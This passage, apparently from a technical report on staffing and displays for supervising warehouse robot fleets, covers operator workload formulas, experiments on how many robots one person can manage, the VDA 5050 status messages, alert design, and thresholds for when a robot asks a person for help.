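WT combines the time a machine spends in the queue with the time it loses because the operator lacks situation awareness (knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next).

They tested the idea on 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones through two 30-minute missions, one with seven events that called for re-planning and one with 13. Three people worked with each of four levels of software support. The lowest was a table of times, and the highest was a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

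Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. When the operator had not noticed a problem, waits averaged 264 seconds. These longer waits made up 63 per cent of all delay in the quieter mission and 72 per cent in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula for the busier mission, estimated capacity fell by 36 per cent even with the most automated software, and by up to 67 per cent with other versions.

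Three people per version is too few to trust the exact percentages, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the times in seconds do not carry over to a warehouse. Supervisors should also notice a problem sooner when a warehouse robot raises an exception. The finding applies more strongly to robots that do not report their problems. A robot that has stood beside a pillar for four minutes without detecting that it is stuck will not appear in any queue, so someone has to spot it.

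However, the corrected formula is a poor tool for staffing. With the 4.5-minute wait from the example, fan-out falls from 81 to 21, yet in the queue calculation the same supervisor handles 60 robots and is free for a quarter of the hour. The formula counts each robot's waiting time as the supervisor's time, but several robots can wait at once. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a more cautious upper limit and do not claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

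Some of the lost time does occupy the supervisor, who has to reorient at each switch between robots. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this reorientation from the rest of the interaction. A warehouse that times exceptions from the first click will miss any reorientation before it. If the supervisor of the example fleet reads the screen for 30 seconds before clicking, each exception really takes two minutes, and 30 of them fill the hour.

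### Leaving some of the hour free

Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier studies as evidence that performance gets significantly worse once operators are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Their own experiment did not test this threshold. In the example warehouse, one person reaches 70 per cent when handling 28 exceptions an hour, the number generated by 56 robots, so a fleet of 60 is slightly too large for one person.

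Going from 56 robots to 60 increases the wait only from 3.5 minutes to 4.5. The 70 per cent utilisation threshold is useful because it leaves a supervisor 18 minutes an hour to watch for silent robots, talk to technicians and check that a closed aisle is still closed. This work does not shrink when exceptions increase, so a busier supervisor is likely to neglect it first.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators supervising independent robots and reached a compatible result using a different method. Their simulation suggested that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

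### Experiments with small teams

Laboratory studies have usually found limits far below 56, largely because participants had to direct the robots as well as help them. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, set out to check the formula by experiment. People assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task, and adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014).

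*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) tested which part of a search task limits the number of robots one person can supervise. It compared people who did the whole task with people who only explored or only looked for victims, using teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. The people doing the whole task could not manage 12 robots and found half as many victims as those who only looked for victims. They explored about as well as those who only explored, which suggested that navigation was the bottleneck. Warehouse robots already navigate on their own, so the study gives a reason to expect that one person can supervise more of them, though it did not measure how many more.

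People can also be slow to see that they have too many robots. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, had 16 people use two, four, six or eight robots to collect objects from a simulated building. Each mission lasted eight minutes, and participants lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, participants could have kept their scores up by leaving the extra robots idle, but only three did. The others sent too many in and spent the last minute trying to get them out. Employers should therefore limit fleet size in advance rather than wait for supervisors to report that they are overloaded.

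The number of robots also changes during a shift as some break down and others return from charging. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested 34 people online with seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to report at least as much effort as when the number had stayed the same. Increases of eight drones or more made their answers less accurate.

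A supervisor who takes over a colleague's 30 robots at lunchtime faces a much bigger jump than the one in the experiment. But the experiment measured only watching, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most of the watching in practice. The result is a reason to hand robots over in stages and at quiet times, but it doesn't show how many to hand over at once.

These studies did not compare central with decentralised coordination. *Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025) did, in a simulation of 4 to 10 robots dismantling a nuclear site with a simulated human. The type of coordination made a significant difference only in the smaller teams. Human intervention lengthened the time to complete a request at every team size, whereas a human who worked alongside the robots shortened it. Because the researchers programmed the human's behaviour, the result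 is weak evidence of how a real supervisor would cope with robots that swap tasks among themselves.

### Sharing a fleet or splitting it

A warehouse with two supervisors can give each of them half the robots or let both answer any robot. In the queue calculation for the example fleet, the average wait is 54 seconds if each supervisor looks after 30 robots alone, compared with 15 seconds if they share all 60. Waits are longer with separate halves because a robot may wait for one busy supervisor while the other has nothing to do.

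In *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli compared two ways of assigning robots to pairs of operators. Twenty-four two-person teams each used 24 simulated robots to search for victims in three 25-minute sessions. In some teams each person controlled 12 robots, and in the others both people could see and control all 24.

Teams that shared the robots found about as many victims as teams that did not, but their members reported a lower workload. The difference was clearest for the team member with the higher workload, and Gao and colleagues suggest that partners backed each other up. Teams that shared robots also talked more, averaging 178 seconds of conversation a session against 53. The time from a victim appearing on camera to someone marking it did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, although the queue calculation predicts a faster response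 when robots are shared.

The search task may explain this. Operators had to spot each victim among many small videos, so a large part of the delay came before anyone knew there was a request to answer. Warehouse robots that raise their own exceptions are closer to the queue in the calculation, so sharing should save more time there. But two people who can both command the same robot need a way to see who is already dealing with it.

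### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest numbers come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The paper studies the programme's final field exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town on a US Army base. A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground vehicles that searched buildings and dealt with simulated threats.

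Two people took turns as commander, and sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. An algorithm used these signals to estimate their workload every five seconds. Across 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) counted as overload.

The vehicles used hybrid coordination. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the dispatcher, a central program, could select suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles then planned their own paths, and those that blocked one another tried to resolve the conflict themselves before the commander stepped in. A plan prepared before the mission could launch dozens of vehicles with one signal. The fan-out formula does not describe this arrangement well, because it assumes a person attends to robots one at a time.

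Overload rose when the commander had to deal with vehicles individually or find out what had happened to them. On a day with important visitors, the team sent out as many vehicles as possible for the first 35 minutes, and 16 per cent of the estimates in that period counted as overload. The longest unbroken overload of that shift came later and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. The longest of the whole exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day, during repeated radio and software failures. One commander described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the dispatcher to choose vehicles and had to make every choice by hand.

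A warehouse can learn from this pattern, but the headline number needs several qualifications. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Other staff watched for safety, changed batteries and ran the dispatcher. On the visitors' day, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the visitors left, but up to 30 of them were simulated, and the 103 may not all have been active at once. The two commanders worked together in the largest shift, which had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones.

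The workload estimates are also uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model to estimate visual workload, even though watching was probably a large part of the job. Stress appears to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. The trials establish that trained experts can direct about a hundred vehicles through group commands for an hour or more, but not that a warehouse employee could answer separate requests from a hundred robots through an eight-hour shift.

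### Why published ratios are hard to compare

Delivery companies sometimes publish how many robots one person supervises. Drawing on a Korea Times report, Rojas (2026) writes in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that one operator in Seoul now supervises more than 20 of the pavement robots Woowa Brothers runs for its Baemin delivery service, up from two or three at the start. Over two years, remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original rate.

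These numbers are consistent with each other. If each robot needs an eighth as many interventions, and operators are as busy and take as long over each one as before, then each operator can supervise eight times as many robots, or 16 to 24. So the improvement seems to have come from the robots needing less help, with little change in how fast people give it.

The 99.2 per cent in the title is the share of distance that the robots covered without human intervention. It is of little use for staffing because it does not measure operators' time. A robot waiting at a kerb for an operator covers no distance, and the remaining 0.8 per cent could take up anywhere from a few seconds of an operator's day to most of it.

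Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 pavement robots in the US, announced in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut supervisor interventions by a third in its early rollout, as Rojas also reports. If each intervention took as long as before, a supervisor could then cover 50% more robots. But better software tends to remove the easy cases first, so the remaining interventions may take longer on average, which would reduce the gain.

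Delivery drones need similar ratios to make money. In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams told Oregon State University that deploying them at scale "will require a single person to be responsible for very large numbers". Adams is describing a business requirement, not a ratio that any operator has reported.

The same number of robots per operator can mean very different amounts of work. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements of a single robot to estimate how busy one operator would be supervising ten robots learning each of four tasks. The estimates range from 8.5 per cent for the task that is easiest to supervise to 30.8 per cent for the most demanding. According to the paper, these averages do not show the most alerts that could arrive together or the longest a robot could wait.

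The next table does the same for four warehouses, each with 60 robots and one supervisor. The wait times depend on the queue assumptions given earlier.

| Exceptions an hour | Average handling time | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 seconds | 25% | 30 seconds |
| 90 | 30 seconds | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| 30 | 90 seconds | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 83% | 25 minutes |

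All four could advertise a ratio of 60 to one. A buyer who hears such a figure should ask how many exceptions each robot raises per hour, how long a person takes to resolve one, and whether that time includes working out what went wrong. Knowing who else is on duty also helps, since technicians and remote helpers may do work the ratio leaves out.

With those figures, a site can turn the calculation round and find its own number:

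robots per supervisor = 60 × target utilisation / (exceptions per robot per hour × handling time in minutes)

For the example warehouse at 70 per cent utilisation, this is 60 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 1.5), or 56 robots. To keep the average wait to 90 seconds or less, utilisation has to fall to 50 per cent, which lowers the limit to 40 robots. The exception rate should be measured on the site's own floor and include its busiest hours, because a fleet that averages 30 exceptions an hour over a shift may raise 38 in the hour before the lorries leave.

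## Choosing what robots report during normal work

The supervisor of the example warehouse spends 45 minutes of each hour on exceptions, which leaves 15 for watching the rest of the fleet. Nearly everything they can watch comes from status reports, so the content of those reports and the way software condenses them determine which problems the supervisor can find before a robot raises an exception.

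### What a status message contains

Two German industry associations, the VDA for carmakers and the VDMA for machine builders, developed a message format called VDA 5050 so that one control system can run robots from several manufacturers. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) describes the current version. The format is voluntary and assumes that a central fleet control assigns orders, but a decentralised fleet could send the same messages to a supervisor's screen. Each robot reports its whole condition in a single "state" message, so the position, order and battery level in it describe the same moment.

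| Part of the message | Contents | Use to a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Running number, time, manufacturer, serial number | Shows the report's age and any gap before it |
| Maps and zones | The maps and zone rules stored on the robot, and which are in force | Shows whether the robot has the latest list of closed aisles |
| Order | Order number, last point reached, points still ahead | Shows progress, or the lack of it |
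| Planned path | Intended route, with arrival times at nearby points | Shows where the robot is likely to go next |
| Position and speed | Coordinates, heading, speed, and whether the robot knows where it is | Places the robot on the map |
| Load | What the robot carries, if it can tell | Shows which goods are stuck with a stopped robot |
| Driving and paused | Two yes-or-no entries | Separates a paused robot from one that has stopped for another reason |
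| Requests | Requests to enter a zone or leave a set path | Shows a robot waiting for permission |
| Actions | Progress of each step, such as picking up a bin | Shows which step failed |
| Power | Charge, battery health, remaining range | Warns of robots that will soon drop out |
| Operating mode | Automatic, manual, service and others | Shows whether fleet control or a person on the floor has the robot |
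| Errors and information | Active faults at four levels of severity, and free-form notes | Points to the cause of a problem |
| Safety | Emergency stop, and any object inside the protective field | Explains a sudden halt |

VDA (2026) describes this version as the first to reflect key characteristics of robots that plan their own routes. These robots must include their intended path in every state message, which gives the supervisor some warning of what they will do next.

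The format has no dedicated field for the reason behind a change. A robot that takes over an order reports the new order number, and one that makes a detour reports the new path, but neither has to give the reason. The free-form notes could hold an explanation, such as "took order from robot 17, which is low on charge". VDA reserves these notes for display and debugging and forbids fleet control from acting on them, so they suit a message meant for a person.

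MassRobotics, a US robotics organisation, first published a simpler format in May 2021. According to Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, it consists of a setup message and a status message that includes the robot's destination. MassRobotics co-founder Daniel Theobald says in Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics, Partners Demonstrate Interoperability Standard at AMR and Logistics Week* that robots can share their status, location, speed and direction without their makers having to disclose proprietary maps. This helps robots of different makes keep track of one another. An international standard on the same subject had reached its final draft by May 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/FDIS 21423* (2026).

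### From 360 messages a minute to one screen

VDA requires a robot to send a state message whenever something relevant changes, such as its order, its load or its list of errors, and at least every 30 seconds. If each of the 60 robots in the example warehouse reports every ten seconds on average, the fleet sends 360 messages a minute, or about 173,000 in a shift. At 30 exceptions an hour, that is 720 state messages for every exception. Nobody can read them all, so software has to select or combine them.

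It can group them by robot, by zone or for the whole fleet, and the choice affects which faults the supervisor sees.

| View | What it displays | Faults that show | Faults that vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot | Position, task, battery, errors, time since the robot last moved | A flat battery, a lost position, a robot stuck beside a pillar | An order that every robot avoids, or congestion among healthy robots |
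| Each zone | Orders collected, robots present, average speed | A blocked aisle, a radio dead spot, a slippery patch of floor | A worn robot that loses a little time in every zone it visits |
| Whole fleet | Orders an hour, time lost to congestion, spread of waiting times | A general slowdown, a shortage of charged robots | One stopped robot out of 60, or one blocked aisle |

Some faults lie in how the robots are arranged, not in any single robot. In *Human-robot swarm interaction with limited situational awareness*, Kapellmann, Salomons and Kolling (2016) studied simulated robots that tried to gather in a single cluster but were blocked by walls. The operator had no bird's-eye view and could deal with only one robot at a time. Any robot in such a swarm could correctly report nearby neighbours even though the swarm had split into several groups.

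### A blocked aisle behind a normal average

Suppose the example warehouse has 20 equally busy aisles. Orders arrive steadily at 1,000 an hour, including 50 for goods in aisle 12, and each order waits four minutes before a robot collects it. The robots are always busy. At 10:00 a stack of cartons collapses across the entrance to aisle 12. Robots that reach it turn back and take other orders. None of them raises an exception, because each still has work to do.

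By 10:30 the robots have collected 500 orders, the usual number for half an hour. Their average wait has fallen from four minutes to about three, because robots that would have gone to aisle 12 are serving the other aisles and have shortened the queue there. The fleet view looks slightly better than normal, and the robot view shows 60 healthy robots. But 28 orders for goods in aisle 12 are still waiting, the oldest for more than half an hour.

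The average hides the blockage partly because aisle 12 accounts for only 5 per cent of the work. More importantly, the average includes only orders that robots have collected, so it leaves out the longest delays. A chart of the spread of waiting times would also leave them out if it used only collected orders. The software should measure how long open orders have been waiting. At 10:30, that measure shows 20 orders that have waited more than ten minutes, compared with none on a normal morning.

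A zone view can reveal the blockage much sooner. Robots normally collect an order from aisle 12 every 72 seconds on average. If collections happen at random times, a warning whenever an aisle goes five minutes without one would produce about 15 false warnings an hour across the 20 aisles. A ten-minute limit would reduce that to about one every four hours and still alert the supervisor to the real blockage by 10:10.

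This works only if the zones are small enough. If each zone covered five aisles, a blocked aisle would cut the number of collections in ten minutes from about 42 to 33, which is within the ordinary variation. Even with one zone per aisle, a ten-minute count uses all the time allowed in the earlier table for closing an aisle after a carton falls. The first robot that turns back could report the blockage sooner, but whether it does depends on its exception threshold.

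### Late, missing and contradictory reports

In a decentralised fleet, software has to work out from separate reports which robot holds which order. For example, when robot 17 passes an order to robot 41, both robots appear to hold it if robot 41's report arrives first, and neither does if robot 17's arrives first.

Under the VDA format, a robot reports a new order immediately, so this confusion should be brief. But the network delivers state messages on a "best effort" basis, without checking that they arrive, and if one is lost, the next may not come for up to 30 seconds. Each message header includes a running number, so receiving message 812 and then 814 is evidence that 813 is missing. But the gap can't be detected until 814 arrives.

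When robots relay one another's messages, an old report that has passed through three neighbours can arrive after a newer one sent directly. The software must therefore sort reports by the time the robot wrote them, which requires synchronised clocks. If two reports still conflict, the screen should list both robots for the order, as in "robot 17 or robot 41", and warn the supervisor if the conflict lasts. Choosing one without notice could send a technician to the wrong robot.

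A robot moving at 2 metres a second can be 20 metres from its last reported position after ten seconds, and 60 metres away, perhaps in another aisle, after 30. The VDA format includes an optional faster message for position and path, which reduces this error but cannot remove it. Each robot's symbol on the map should show how old its data is, for example by fading. A supervisor should never treat an aisle that looks empty on the map as proof that no robot is in it.

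If a map doesn't show how old each robot's last report is, a robot that has stopped reporting looks just like a parked one. The VDA format has a separate connection message that lets the supervisor tell planned silence from a failure. When a robot connects, it leaves a prepared message with the broker, the server that passes messages on. If the connection fails unexpectedly, the broker sends that message, which marks the connection as broken. A robot that disconnects on purpose reports itself as offline, and one that is saving power reports that it is hibernating.

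This method checks only the connection, and VDA says fleet control should not use it to judge the robot's health. A robot's main program could freeze while its radio link stays up. A robot that loses its link keeps driving to the last point fleet control released, so a robot that has stopped reporting may still be moving.

Changi General Hospital in Singapore has a stricter rule for suppliers that connect robots to its shared control software. If the connection drops, the sender must repeat each message until the receiver confirms it or a set time runs out, and the system must then send an alert. Suppliers must also keep every message in a log for at least two weeks. Repeating messages protects the record, but it also means a robot that reconnects may deliver a batch of old positions. Software should log these and keep them off the live map.

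The length of silence that should trigger an alert depends on how many messages the network loses. Suppose the example warehouse loses 2 per cent of its messages at random. Alerting after one missed report would produce about seven false alerts a minute. Alerting after two missed reports in a row would produce eight or nine an hour, and waiting for three, which takes about 30 seconds, would produce only one or two a shift. Losses behind steel racking come in runs, so a real site would get more false alerts than this and should measure its own rate.

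The number and location of silent robots help identify the cause. One silent robot probably has a fault of its own, while five in the same aisle suggest a radio problem. If all 60 fall silent together, the likely cause is the server or the network. In that case, a map that doesn't show how old its data is would still look normal.

### Swarms that build a shared picture

Robots can settle some of these differences among themselves before anything reaches the supervisor. In *Distributed Situational Awareness in Robot Swarms*, Jones, Milner and colleagues (2020) argue that spreading awareness across a swarm makes it more resilient and less dependent on central planners. They add that such a system needs new tools to show that it works safely and to make it intuitive to use.

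Jones and Hauert (2024), in *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms*, worked out a method for small storage systems and tested it in simulation. Each robot starts by assuming that it is at the centre of the swarm. It tracks its own movement and measures the position of any robot within half a metre. Robots that meet exchange estimates and adjust their own, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Precision here is one divided by the square of the typical error. For two estimates, x₁ and x₂, with precisions p₁ and p₂:

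combined position = (p₁ × x₁ + p₂ × x₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

For example, a robot might estimate from its own measurements that it is 10 metres along an aisle, with a typical error of 1 metre, while a neighbour that sights it estimates 12 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the combined estimate is 10.4 metres. After enough meetings, the robots roughly agree on a common frame of reference, so each can interpret the positions that others report.

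They can then exchange sightings of the carriers that hold the goods, but under a different rule. A newer sighting replaces an older one even if it is less precise, because the carrier may have moved. A supervisor's screen could apply the same rule to the contents of an aisle. In one version, once a robot has a sighting of every carrier, it drives towards the one with the oldest sighting. A warehouse could similarly send an idle robot past any aisle with no recent reports. That robot would have found the cartons at aisle 12.

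No robot in this system can calculate how far the shared picture is from the truth. Jones and Hauert could measure the swarm's disagreement only because the simulator tracked every position. The robots had no such measure, so they waited for a period based on how long they took to meet half of the swarm before treating the result as reliable. A supervisor who views the shared picture through one robot can't calculate its error either, and may see a different picture through another robot.

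More communication between robots does not always help either. A paper by Talamali, Saha and colleagues, listed on the University of Sheffield's *Swarm Awareness project* page, states in its title that swarms "adapt better to changes with constrained communication". A designer who wants fuller reports for the supervisor could therefore send them to the supervisor's screen without sending them to every robot.

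### Experiments on displays and awareness

Software that takes over part of a person's work may also leave them less aware of the robots. In 2011, Lewis and Sycara reviewed their group's experiments on this in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*. In one experiment, 60 two-person teams each searched for victims with 24 simulated robots. Half the teams set the robots' routes by hand, and half had software set them.

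Teams with automatic routes found more victims, marked their positions more accurately, and marked them sooner after they appeared on camera. But once these teams had selected the right robot, they took longer to place the mark, which suggests that they knew less about where the robot was and which way it faced. Lewis and Sycara propose that automation shifted people's attention from the map to the video, without necessarily making them more or less aware overall.

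Replacing live video with stored panoramas worked less well. In two further experiments, people who searched the panoramas marked victims less accurately than people who watched live video. Loss of awareness may explain this, but people with live video could also drive closer to a victim and judge the victim's position better.

Warehouse robots plan their own routes, so their supervisor has the same problem as the teams that had to work out where a robot was after selecting it. The screen can help by showing a robot's surroundings and heading as soon as the supervisor selects it, but it should avoid large automatic changes to the view. Early versions of *FleetScape*, the mixed-reality display for drones, automatically centred, rotated and followed the selected drone, and pilots said they lost track of the wider mission. The designers replaced this with a gentler zoom.

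In *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, Brooks, Scerri and colleagues had 30 people search for victims with 12 simulated robots, once with live video from every robot and once with a queue of selected images. Software ranked each image by how much new ground it covered and how likely it was to contain a victim. People found about as many victims either way. With the queue, they missed an average of 7.17 victims that had appeared on camera, compared with 8.67 with live video. They also took manual control of a robot less than once a session with the queue, compared with 16 times with live video.

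Half the participants used a version of the queue that drew a box around each suspected victim, and some of the boxes were false alarms. These participants made 53 per cent more false marks than those without boxes and reported a higher workload. The queue also sometimes returned to an area operators had already dealt with, and people marked the same victim two or three times. A warehouse display that selects reports needs a record of what the supervisor has already handled, or the supervisor may count one fallen carton several times.

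*FleetScape* directly tested the awareness of six experienced drone pilots as they supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings, in seven-minute sessions. The pilots had a three-dimensional model of the site, a flat map and a text board showing each drone's status. The designers had first tried to put everything in the model, but pilots also wanted a stable overview and a compact list of alerts. Three times in each session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

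| Average per session | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status and safety (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (10-point scale) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

With more drones, pilots kept a fair idea of how the job was going but knew much less about the condition of individual drones. Most of that loss came between 5 and 10 drones. Within the mission score, pilots got better at naming the buildings where drones were working but worse at judging how many buildings had finished surfaces. With 15 drones, several pilots mostly stopped planning and reacted to alerts. One described repeatedly running through a mental checklist.

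Judged by total output alone, the largest fleet did best, covering about 482 points with 15 drones, compared with 382 with 10 and 198 with 5. Output per drone was lower with 15, but the pilots' performance may not be the only reason. The site had only 532 points, and 15 drones working at the rate achieved with 10 would have covered more than that.

The scores are rough because the study had six participants, and larger fleets also had more GPS faults to track. The study compared fleet sizes, not displays, so it cannot show that another screen would have done worse. Two pilots did want to group the drones, for example by building, so that they could follow a few groups instead of 15 individual drones, which fits the case for a zone view.

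### What an AI summary can leave out

A language model can turn thousands of reports into a few sentences. In Greenawalt's example, a manager asks Amazon's Project Eluna, "Where should we shift people to avoid a bottleneck?" and receives a recommendation. The announcement came before the planned pilot, which was to start with sorting goods, so it describes the aim but gives no evidence that managers made better decisions.

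For the example warehouse at 10:30, such a system might write: "Throughput is on target. Average waiting time is down to three minutes. No robot reports a fault." Every sentence would be true, but the supervisor would not learn that aisle 12 was blocked. A summary drawn from averages misses the same problems the averages do, and because it reads like a colleague's judgement, the supervisor has less reason to look further.

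Lewis and Sycara distinguish two ways people rely too much on automation. In complacency, a person misses a problem because they no longer check closely. In automation bias, they may notice contrary evidence but assume the machine is right. Here, the supervisor might stop opening the zone view, or might see that nothing has come out of aisle 12 and assume the AI has allowed for it.

A summary is also likely to omit silent robots, since they send nothing to summarise, and to leave out how much of the area it covers. A short selection can be efficient and still miss a large part of that area. In tests of the image queue, Brooks and colleagues found that the ten highest-ranked images showed 70 per cent of the area that the robots had covered in 15 minutes, and that it took 100 images to reach 90 per cent.

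A site can reduce these risks by placing a few fixed lines, calculated by ordinary software, under every summary: how many robots are silent and for how long, the age of the oldest open order, and any aisle with no collections in the past ten minutes. The summary should also give the time of the oldest report it used and link each statement to the reports behind it. The supervisor can then check a surprising claim without searching through 173,000 messages.

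These measures cannot supply information that the robots never recorded. If robot 17 hands an order to robot 41 and neither logs a reason, an AI system asked to explain the handoff can only infer one from positions and battery levels. The supervisor may be unable to tell that inference from a recorded fact unless the system labels it as an inference.

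## Deciding when a robot must ask for help

The robots that turned back from the fallen cartons in aisle 12 raised no exception because nobody had configured them to call a person when an aisle was blocked. Someone has to decide which events call for an exception and set the exception threshold, which is the level of uncertainty or abnormality above which a robot raises one.

### Five kinds of trigger

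The simplest trigger is a fixed rule. A robot might raise an exception when its battery falls below 15 per cent or when its order leads into a closed aisle. Staff can predict what such a rule will do, but it covers only events that someone anticipated.

A timeout raises an alert when a robot has made no progress for a set time. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used two timeouts on a robot exploring unfamiliar ground. One raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. The other raised an alert when the robot had covered no new ground for 10 seconds, which catches a robot that keeps moving without making progress. At aisle 12, every robot stayed busy, so the timeout would have had to apply to each order rather than each robot.

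Low model confidence is a third trigger. Software that recognises objects or plans a grip can attach a confidence score to each answer, and the robot asks for help when the score is too low. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a model that predicts pick quality for Amazon's Robin arms, which picked up to 5 million packages a day during the evaluation. At 5 million picks a day, sending one in a thousand to a person would produce 5,000 requests a day.

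A robot can also diagnose a fault by comparing the result of an action with the expected result. *Stow* (2025) describes an Amazon arm that packs items into fabric shelving. After trying to push an item into a bin, the arm checks how far its gripper has closed. If the gap matches the item's width, the item is still in the gripper, and the arm puts it back for another attempt. The arm recovers without human help, so a fault that a robot diagnoses itself need not become an exception.

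Finally, another robot may report the problem, which helps when the faulty robot cannot report it itself. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, seven robots reliably detected hardware faults in one another, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation. In *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024), simulated robots looked for faults in themselves and in others, and the method remained effective whatever the share of faulty robots.

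A robot that reports a problem may itself be faulty, for example because its camera is dirty. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) handles conflicting data by comparing a robot's usual sources with several backup sources, and uses the number of abnormal comparisons to decide whether to confirm a fault. A warehouse could similarly wait for a second robot's report before sending a technician, unless the first report suggests danger.

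### How a confidence threshold works

Plus One Robotics sells vision software for robot arms that pick parcels. Its chief executive, Erik Nieves, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that the software calls a remote worker, the "crew chief", when its confidence is below a threshold. The crew chief looks at the robot's camera image and chooses the next parcel.

Suppose a robot arm asks for help when a pick scores below a threshold of 0.8. A plain brown box scores 0.95, so the arm picks it up. A shiny bag half hidden under another parcel scores 0.6, so the arm asks for help. It would ask about both at a threshold of 0.97 and about neither at 0.5. The score is only the model's own estimate, so engineers need to check scores against real results before they can take 0.9 to mean that nine picks in ten will succeed.

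A crew chief takes about six seconds to answer each request, and Nieves does not expect that time to fall much further. One crew chief can therefore supervise many more robots only if each robot asks for help less often.

*Robots Work, People Rule*, by Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, reports figures from one of the company's production systems. In this case study, the system asked a person for help only after it detected a failed pick. The company trained the first vision model on about 9,000 images and ran the system for 15 weeks. About 23,000 of about 36,000 pick cycles, or 64 per cent, triggered a request.

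The parcels on site differed too much from the training images. The model's average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects without false detections, was 0.95 on the original test images but 0.58 on images from the site. After engineers retrained it with the crew chiefs' answers, it scored 0.82 on the site's images and still 0.95 on the original ones. Suay and colleagues do not report how far the request rate then fell, which managers would need to know to plan staffing.

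A request rate of 64 per cent would be unworkable at full speed. Nieves puts parcel picking at 25 or more cycles a minute, so each minute one arm would make at least 16 requests and create at least 96 seconds of work for the crew chief. The request rate would have to fall below 3 per cent for one person to look after ten such arms and be busy 70 per cent of the time.

Engineers can also set a threshold from records of normal work. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), researchers gave each normal run of a two-armed robot a series of abnormality scores, smoothed them and kept the highest. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal runs would exceed it. This technique, conformal prediction, needs no examples of failure. Its cap on false alarms holds only while conditions stay the same, and according to the paper, worn hardware,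 drifting sensors and changed surroundings all weaken it. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered examples can make failure detectors more robust to such changes.

A detector that stays under a cap on false alarms can still miss many real failures. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a useless detector can also achieve a low detection time, either by flagging very few runs or by flagging every run immediately.

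### What it costs to catch more

Suppose 80 of the 8,000 tasks in a shift at the example warehouse need help. A sensitive setting catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 7,920 tasks. A stricter setting catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent. The table uses the earlier queue formula, with one supervisor who spends 90 seconds on each alert.

| Per shift | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
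|---|---|---|
| Real problems caught | 76 | 64 |
| Real problems missed | 4 | 16 |
| False alarms | 158 | 16 |
| Total alerts | 234 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 32% | 80% |
| Supervisor's utilisation | 73% | 25% |
| Average wait for an answer | 4.1 minutes | 30 seconds |

The sensitive setting wrongly flags only one normal task in 50, but two of every three alerts are false because normal tasks outnumber the others by 99 to 1. It also produces nearly all of the 30 exceptions an hour assumed for the example fleet, so the threshold could account for much of that supervisor's workload.

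Which setting is better depends on the cost of a miss:

total cost = alerts × cost of an alert + misses × cost of a miss

The sensitive setting produces about 155 more alerts and 12 fewer misses. It is worth using if a miss takes more than about 19 minutes of staff time to fix, which is as long as staff take to handle about 13 alerts. If a typical miss is a bin at the wrong packing station that takes five minutes to sort out, staff spend 200 minutes a shift on alerts and misses with the stricter setting and 372 with the sensitive one. If a typical miss takes an hour to fix, they spend 1,080 minutes with the stricter setting and 592 with the sensitive one.

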